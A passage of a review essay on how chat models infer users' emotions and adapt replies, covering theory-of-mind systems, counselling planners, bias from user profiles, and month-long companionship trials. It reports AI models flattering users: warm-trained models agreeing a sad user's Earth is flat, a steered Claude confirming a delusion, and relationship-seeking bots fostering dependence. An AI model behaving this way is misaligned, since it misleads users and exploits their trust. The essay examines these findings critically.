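The first sum is high when the hypotheses the model favours are plausible and make the person's actions likely. The second part rewards the model for spreading probability across several hypotheses. A planning program or another language model estimates the likelihoods during training, so nobody has to label what the person was thinking.

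The researchers tested this on helpers that watch someone do a household task, guess the goal and fetch things. Training raised the time saved by a helper using Qwen3-4B from 2.3% to 19.1%. When the trained model could give only one hypothesis, the saving fell to 10.3%. Keeping several hypotheses open was therefore useful, as it was in John's case.

In a simpler grid world, helpers that used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash saved no time. Their guesses about the goal kept changing, so they kept turning around before they reached anything. The models answered without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. A chat model that guessed John's mood from scratch with every message could be similarly inconsistent, soothing him in one reply and lecturing him in the next.

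Twelve people also did the household tasks with a helper. MindZero saved them 19.7% of their time and Gemini 3 Flash saved 23.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that inference learned without labels works with real people. But the goals of people setting tables were much easier to infer from their actions than John's feelings are from a question about t-tests.

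### Choosing what to say to a client

The system in *Know You Before You Speak* applies the same kind of inference to counselling. It is for motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is how ready the client is: not considering change, considering it or preparing for it. After each message, the system updates its belief about this state and predicts how the client would respond to various actions. It then chooses the action with the lowest

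*G* = expected uncertainty about the client afterwards + expected distance from the desired outcome

Because of the first term, the system may ask a question just to learn more about the client. If John's state is unclear and his reply would reveal it, asking "Which part stopped making sense?" could be better than either reassuring him or giving him an answer.

Using Qwen3-8B, the system brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the point of preparing to change, compared with 52.0% for the best existing method. Removing any one of the belief, the predictions or the method of choosing actions lowered the figure to 62.1%. The 75.9% and 62.1% figures fit a sample of 29 clients, so each drop amounts to about four clients. The simulator used the same stages of readiness as the system, and real clients may not move through them so neatly.

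The study compares its system with a long prompt that asks a language model to infer the client's stage. The system identified the current stage correctly 68.9% of the time and the prompt 66.7%, a difference of about nine turns out of 427. On a second collection of conversations, the system scored 63.9% with Qwen3-8B, and the prompt scored 60.2% with Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. The added structure helped slightly with recognising the client's state, so any larger benefit must come from planning what to do about it.

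The formulas also make the system look more separate from the language model than it is. The system uses fixed prompts to have a language model carry out the updates and predictions, so the model still does most of the inference. If the model makes systematic errors in interpreting clients, those errors will affect both its estimates of their state and its predictions of their responses.

### Clinical rules and graphs

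Lee and colleagues note that many deployed mental-health systems still use rules or older neural networks because these are predictable and easy to control, although the conversations are less flexible. The review doesn't show whether users benefit, because it excluded studies of clinical effectiveness and user experience.

Some designs from 2026 try to keep both advantages. *SAGE* (2026) describes an online counselling system with a graph between the message and the reply. The graph links what the person writes to clinical categories, which the system uses to infer their mental state. It also represents the structure of a clinical conversation. The system passes this knowledge to the language model as "soft prompts", lists of numbers that the network processes as if they were words. A counsellor could check the categories in the graph, but the final step is still hard to inspect because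 people can't read the soft prompts.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) discusses guardrails for mental-health chatbots. Clinicians help write these guardrails, and a program can check them. A rule might require every reply to a message about suicide to include a crisis line number. Such a rule can prevent a dangerous omission, and a clinic can verify that it always works once the system has recognised the message. But it sets the same minimum for everyone and doesn't adapt the rest of the reply to the person.

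Few of the systems in this section have had real users:

| System | Explicit part | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid proposed by Hota and colleagues | Appraisal model | Not built |
| SymbolicToM | Graphs of beliefs | Questions about stories |
| Thought tracing | Weighted hypotheses | Questions about stories and conversations |
| AutoToM | Bayesian model of a person | Questions about stories and videos; simulated household tasks |
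| *Know You Before You Speak* | Belief about readiness to change | Simulated clients |
| MindZero | Planner that uses weighted hypotheses | Simulated tasks; 12 people doing household tasks |

None of these tests shows that an explicit component makes a chat model better at comforting or teaching a real person.

### Adding voice and bodily signals

If John types a calm one-line question, no program can find his panic in the text. A trembling voice or a racing heart might reveal it. EchoChat already uses tone of voice to detect sarcasm.

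A probabilistic model can treat another signal as one more likelihood. Suppose John has a fast pulse, and that 70% of panicking students have one, as do 60% of confident students who are eager to see their results. The probability that he is panicking rises only from 67% to 70%. His pulse shows that he is excited but gives little evidence of whether the excitement is pleasant. His voice may be more informative, but it partly repeats the evidence from his words, so the program must again avoid counting that evidence twice.

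Experiments with such signals haven't yet answered the main question. When AutoToM answered questions about videos, another method first converted the videos to text, so AutoToM's Bayesian component worked only with descriptions. In *PresenceBench*, models did not clearly do better when given the user's correct state than when given a wrong one. More information about a user's state helps little unless the model uses it correctly in its reply.

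### Narrow categories and misread messages

People who design explicit models have to decide in advance what the model can represent. OCC has 22 types of emotion, and the counselling system has three stages of readiness. Adding structure that doesn't fit can evidently make a model worse. LIMP scored 76.6% on the benchmark it was designed for but averaged 48.9% over all five benchmarks, well below the 63.4% of the language model it used.

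Even simple rules can be wrong about people. Sclar and colleagues gave 20 people a ToMi story in which Oliver moves an object from a basket to another container after Ethan has gone to the kitchen. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks the hat is still in the basket. When the same template used an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, probably because people used knowledge that wasn't in the template, that a pantry is usually in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple.

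AutoToM and thought tracing address this objection by having a language model propose the hypotheses, and AutoToM also chooses its variables. This makes them much less narrow, but more dependent on the language model whose mistakes they are supposed to correct.

Errors in reading the text also carry over into the explicit part. When Sclar and colleagues reworded their stories, SymbolicToM made more mistakes in adding and deleting links, and every later answer used the faulty graph. If the language model misses John's apology, the program will produce the wrong strategy even though its calculation is correct.

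One reply is that explicit errors are easier to find. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built an interface for AutoToM and give an example of a person's feedback improving its model. A tutoring service could show John the line "You seem stressed" and let him delete it. He could also tell an ordinary chat model that he isn't stressed, but only if he knew it was treating him as stressed. Another reply is that the language model can pass on probabilities instead of verdicts. If it outputs a probability of only 60% that John apologised, the program can give the apology less weight.

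Saxena and colleagues found that small models answered most questions about changing mental states wrongly even when they had a correct table of those states. This supports using a program for the next step too, as SymbolicToM does, instead of giving the table back to the network.

### Will general methods overtake it?

In 2023, GPT-3 and GPT-4 needed SymbolicToM's graphs to answer questions about simple stories. By 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 73.5% on the more difficult Hi-ToM without any graphs, slightly more than AutoToM. In the household trial, an unmodified Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as the specially trained MindZero. If someone builds an elaborate model of the user today, next year's language model may therefore do better without it.

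MindZero moves most of the probabilistic reasoning into training, so that reasoning adds no computation when the model is in use. On questions about household tasks and block-building, the trained models beat AutoToM and thought tracing running on the same small language models, and used far less computing power. The finished system still divides the work usefully, since the network writes hypotheses that people can read and a separate planner acts on them. Explicit structure may therefore be most valuable for training a network and for making decisions, while the network does the inference.

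A similar method might work for conversation. Researchers could train a model to write hypotheses about John's state and reward those that make his next message likely. "He is panicking and won't read a long answer" predicts "Sorry, I'm still lost" better than "He is confident" does, and ordinary conversations contain millions of next messages to train on. But the model might learn to write hypotheses that fit almost any message. In the household tasks, the hypothesis that someone wants every object in the house explains anything they pick up, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a language model mark such goals as implausible. That check wouldn't exclude "John has mixed feelings", which is plausible but would explain almost any message he might send.

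## When does tailoring a reply to the user's state help, and when does it harm?

Better training, written records and probabilistic user models can all make a reply depend more on the user's state. Whether that helps depends on which parts of the reply change. John's panic affects how much he can take in, what he needs to read first and whether he would welcome a joke, but it doesn't affect which test suits his data.

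Manner and content aren't always easy to separate. If a teacher saves the assumptions behind the test for a second message, John learns less tonight, but he hasn't read anything false and can still ask. But if the teacher tells John that his t-tests are fine because John seems close to tears, he will hand in a wrong analysis. Leaving something out can do the same harm if John acts on the reply before he finds out what is missing.

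### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a model trained to be warmer also gives worse answers. The figures below come from their revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in the style of a close friend who acknowledges the user's feelings. They told GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B up to GPT-4o, on the warm replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

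The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.43. The range given in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The researchers also tried adding a personal remark or a wrong belief to each question. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

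| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| A remark expressing any emotion | 8.87 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A remark expressing admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In their illustration, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the user, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

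The warm models answer differently when the user is sad, but a sad person needs correct medical information as much as anyone else, so this change isn't adaptation.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so they hadn't become less capable overall. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 6.99 points. In the best control, the researchers trained three of the models on curt versions of the same replies, and the resulting error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'.

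That control also helps separate the effect of warmth from the effect of errors in the training data. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so GPT-4o may have introduced factual errors into the others. But according to the preprint, GPT-4o made the curt replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most of those errors should have carried over. The curt models didn't get consistently worse, so warmth is a more likely cause of the warm models' decline than errors in the data.

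However, this training made the models warm towards everybody. The experiment therefore shows the harm a fixed warm manner can do, but doesn't measure the effects of adapting to each user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, and leave open whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty. All five models date from 2024, and newer training methods may already do better.

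### Who the user is, not how they feel

A model can also interpret an emotion differently because of the user's age, class or culture. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, with and without a description of the user in memory. GPT-4o had previously outscored psychology students on this test. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 users, one with money and good connections and one facing obstacles in those areas.

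The questions are about other people. In one of them, Kevin learns out of the blue that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The right answer is joy, whether a wealthy executive or a struggling single mother is asking. The researchers also removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, which left 33. These are some of the results (percentages correct):

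| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models, mostly large ones, did significantly better for advantaged users, by about 1 to 5 points, while Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. With only 33 questions, each answer is worth three points, so I would not rely on the exact size of these gaps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, including any user profile lowered scores by much more than the gap between the two kinds of user.

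The errors seem to come from using the profile where it isn't relevant. In their written reasoning, most models brought the user's background into questions about somebody else. Training can reduce this problem. After Gemma-2-2B was trained on 500 examples that favoured answers which ignored the profile, its gap went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged users, but it became worse at following instructions.

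A user's background can be relevant when they ask about their own stress. For example, advice to take a week off is little use to someone with two jobs and no paid leave. *The Personalization Trap* opens with a similar example, but questions about another person, such as Kevin, can't show whether a model handles such cases well.

Malik and colleagues instead used 300 first-person accounts of emotional events. They attached 315 personas, combining age, gender and culture, to each account and had four older models name the emotion and write a reply. The models inferred weaker emotions when the persona came from a Confucian culture. Llama-3-70B used words such as "filial" and "piety" more often in its replies to these personas, and "mate" and "dude" more often in its replies to men. If a profile said that John came from Seoul, such a model might bring up his parents when replying to his panic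 about t-tests.

The shifts in inferred emotion were small, at most about 0.04 for Llama on a scale from 0 to 1. Unequal replies could still be fair, since people from different cultures may want different kinds of comfort, but nobody from these groups rated the replies. The clearer problem is that a profile doesn't show whether John is panicking or confident.

### Acting on a wrong guess

A model that attends to the user's state can still misjudge it. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a support app for 14 days. In each of 1,093 sessions, a user described an event and rated on nine-point scales how pleasant their feelings were, how in control they felt and how worked up they were. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the description. Its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at 0.67 for pleasantness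 and 0.54 for control, but only 0.24 for how worked up they were.

Eight of the 19 said the app had recognised the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one said. Another began softening her wording so that the app wouldn't exaggerate her feelings. These mistakes mattered because the app chose its strategy partly from its estimate of the emotion's intensity.

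Users' ratings of how well Claude understood them barely correlated with the size of its errors (between −0.01 and 0.10). Almost all the ratings were high, which left little variation to correlate and meant that users rarely signalled a mistake. They wrote corrections in 4% of sessions, and the app asked for one only after a middling or low rating.

Some wrong guesses are more dangerous. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours keep moving his bins and he thinks they are watching him. A model might assume he is paranoid and respond to the fear by saying that this sounds terrifying and he should keep the curtains closed. If he was merely annoyed, the reply gives him a reason to be afraid. If he really was paranoid, it confirms the delusion. Claude did this with the supposedly prophetic paintings when Anthropic steered it towards "loving". Treating him as ill is no better if the neighbours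 are in fact moving his bins.

A safer reply would acknowledge that feeling watched is unpleasant, ask what he has seen, and not claim to know what the neighbours are doing. Such a reply would be appropriate whether or not the guess is right.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most researchers stop measuring when the conversation ends. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) audits 91 papers on empathetic dialogue, mental-health chatbots and AI companions, and classifies none as longitudinal. Of the 60 that describe a system, 57 aim only at relief and three aim at the user's own capability. A chatbot that calms John each time he panics before an assignment provides relief, even if he never learns to start one without it.

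Two large trials have followed people for a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model, steered to be anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

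At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear effect on loneliness and social connection.

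This is good evidence that a month of extra warmth does little for the average person's well-being. It isn't evidence about adaptation, because each version was as warm on people's good days as on their bad ones. The trial came a little closer to testing adaptation by also varying whether the model could see earlier conversations, but this had no effect on health either. Even without that access, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more personalised than the distant ones, by 13 points out of 100, so users can evidently mistake warmth for attention to them as individuals.

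The other trial, by MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so growing loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than going without.

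Whether people want an AI's support also affects how they experience it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who preferred the AI rated it well above the human. People who preferred a human found the AI more satisfying, but not clearly more empathic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference probably came from how people received them. The study doesn't show that offering a choice improves the experience, because those who preferred the AI already had a higher opinion of it.

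After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In the month-long trial with OpenAI, preferences also shifted from people towards AI when the conversations turned personal. A user's willingness to come back is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is good for them.

### How far should a model go?

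The case for inferring a condition that the user hasn't mentioned is strongest in a crisis. Someone who is thinking of suicide may ask only how many tablets are dangerous, and a plain answer could help them die. But crises are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag people who aren't in one. Suppose that 1% of users are in a crisis, and that a model detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) Then

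P(crisis | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

About 85% of the flagged users are not in a crisis. Asking a flagged user a gentle question or mentioning a helpline is still reasonable, because it is a minor burden. Calling the police on this evidence would be much harder to defend.

Privacy matters more outside a crisis. John chose to give the model his exam scores, but he didn't choose to tell it that he panics easily. One position lets the model use that inference in its reply, but requires his consent before a company stores it or uses it for something else, such as selling him tutoring, because John can object to a reply that treats him as panicked but not to a record he doesn't know about. A stricter position, that the model shouldn't draw such conclusions at all without his consent, is less workable because it would rule out the inferences any good teacher makes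 on reading his message.

Users may not protect themselves by withholding personal information. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated their comfort with sharing it at 68 out of 100 on average, and relationship-seeking models raised that rating slightly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants in the trial with OpenAI gave explicit, informed consent to the analysis of their individual data. A chatbot that keeps a lasting record of users' moods could also ask for explicit consent.

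Another test is whether the user would endorse the adaptation if they knew what the model had inferred, how that changed the reply and what effects it would have. John would probably be glad to learn that the model gave him one step at a time because he seemed panicked, but he would be angry to learn that it called a wrong analysis fine for the same reason. If it's true that most people get stuck where he did, hearing so can still comfort him after he learns why the model mentioned it, whereas false praise stops working once he finds out.

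The test is hard to apply when the person's condition affects their judgment. The man with the bins may reject any reply that doesn't confirm that his neighbours are spying on him. A model could try to work out what he would want when he was well, but it couldn't check the answer, and "he would thank me later" can excuse a lot of manipulation. The user would also need to know about long-term effects, since someone who approves of a warm companion on the first day might change their mind after seeing the trial's results.

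### Showing users the model's reflections

Users can approve or correct an inference only if they know about it. The Harvard dashboard and Transluce's decoders try to read a model's assumptions from its activations. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) instead had GPT-4o mini write an "inner thought" of up to six words before each reply, such as "Feeling their uncertainty and worry".

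In their experiment, 188 people talked to the chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. The model wrote thoughts under the same instructions for everyone, but only half of the participants saw them, in a separate box. This display was the only planned difference between the groups. The median rating for perceived empathy was 74.0 out of 100 among those who saw the thoughts and 64.5 among those who didn't. The effect was small compared with the differences between individuals (*r* = 0.17).

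The thoughts made the chatbot seem more empathic, but may not have shown users why it replied as it did. The model wrote them because its prompt told it to, and the experiment didn't test whether they influenced the replies. In some, the model also claims to have feelings, as in "That makes me feel frustrated". Schmidmaier and colleagues warn that displaying such thoughts could lead people to overestimate the system's emotional intelligence, and recommend wording that doesn't claim actual emotions.

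Displaying the model's guesses about a user's state could make wrong guesses harder to catch if the display makes people feel understood whether or not the model is right. A display would be more useful if the user could delete a guess such as "You seem stressed". Researchers could test this by inserting wrong inferences and counting how many of them users correct.
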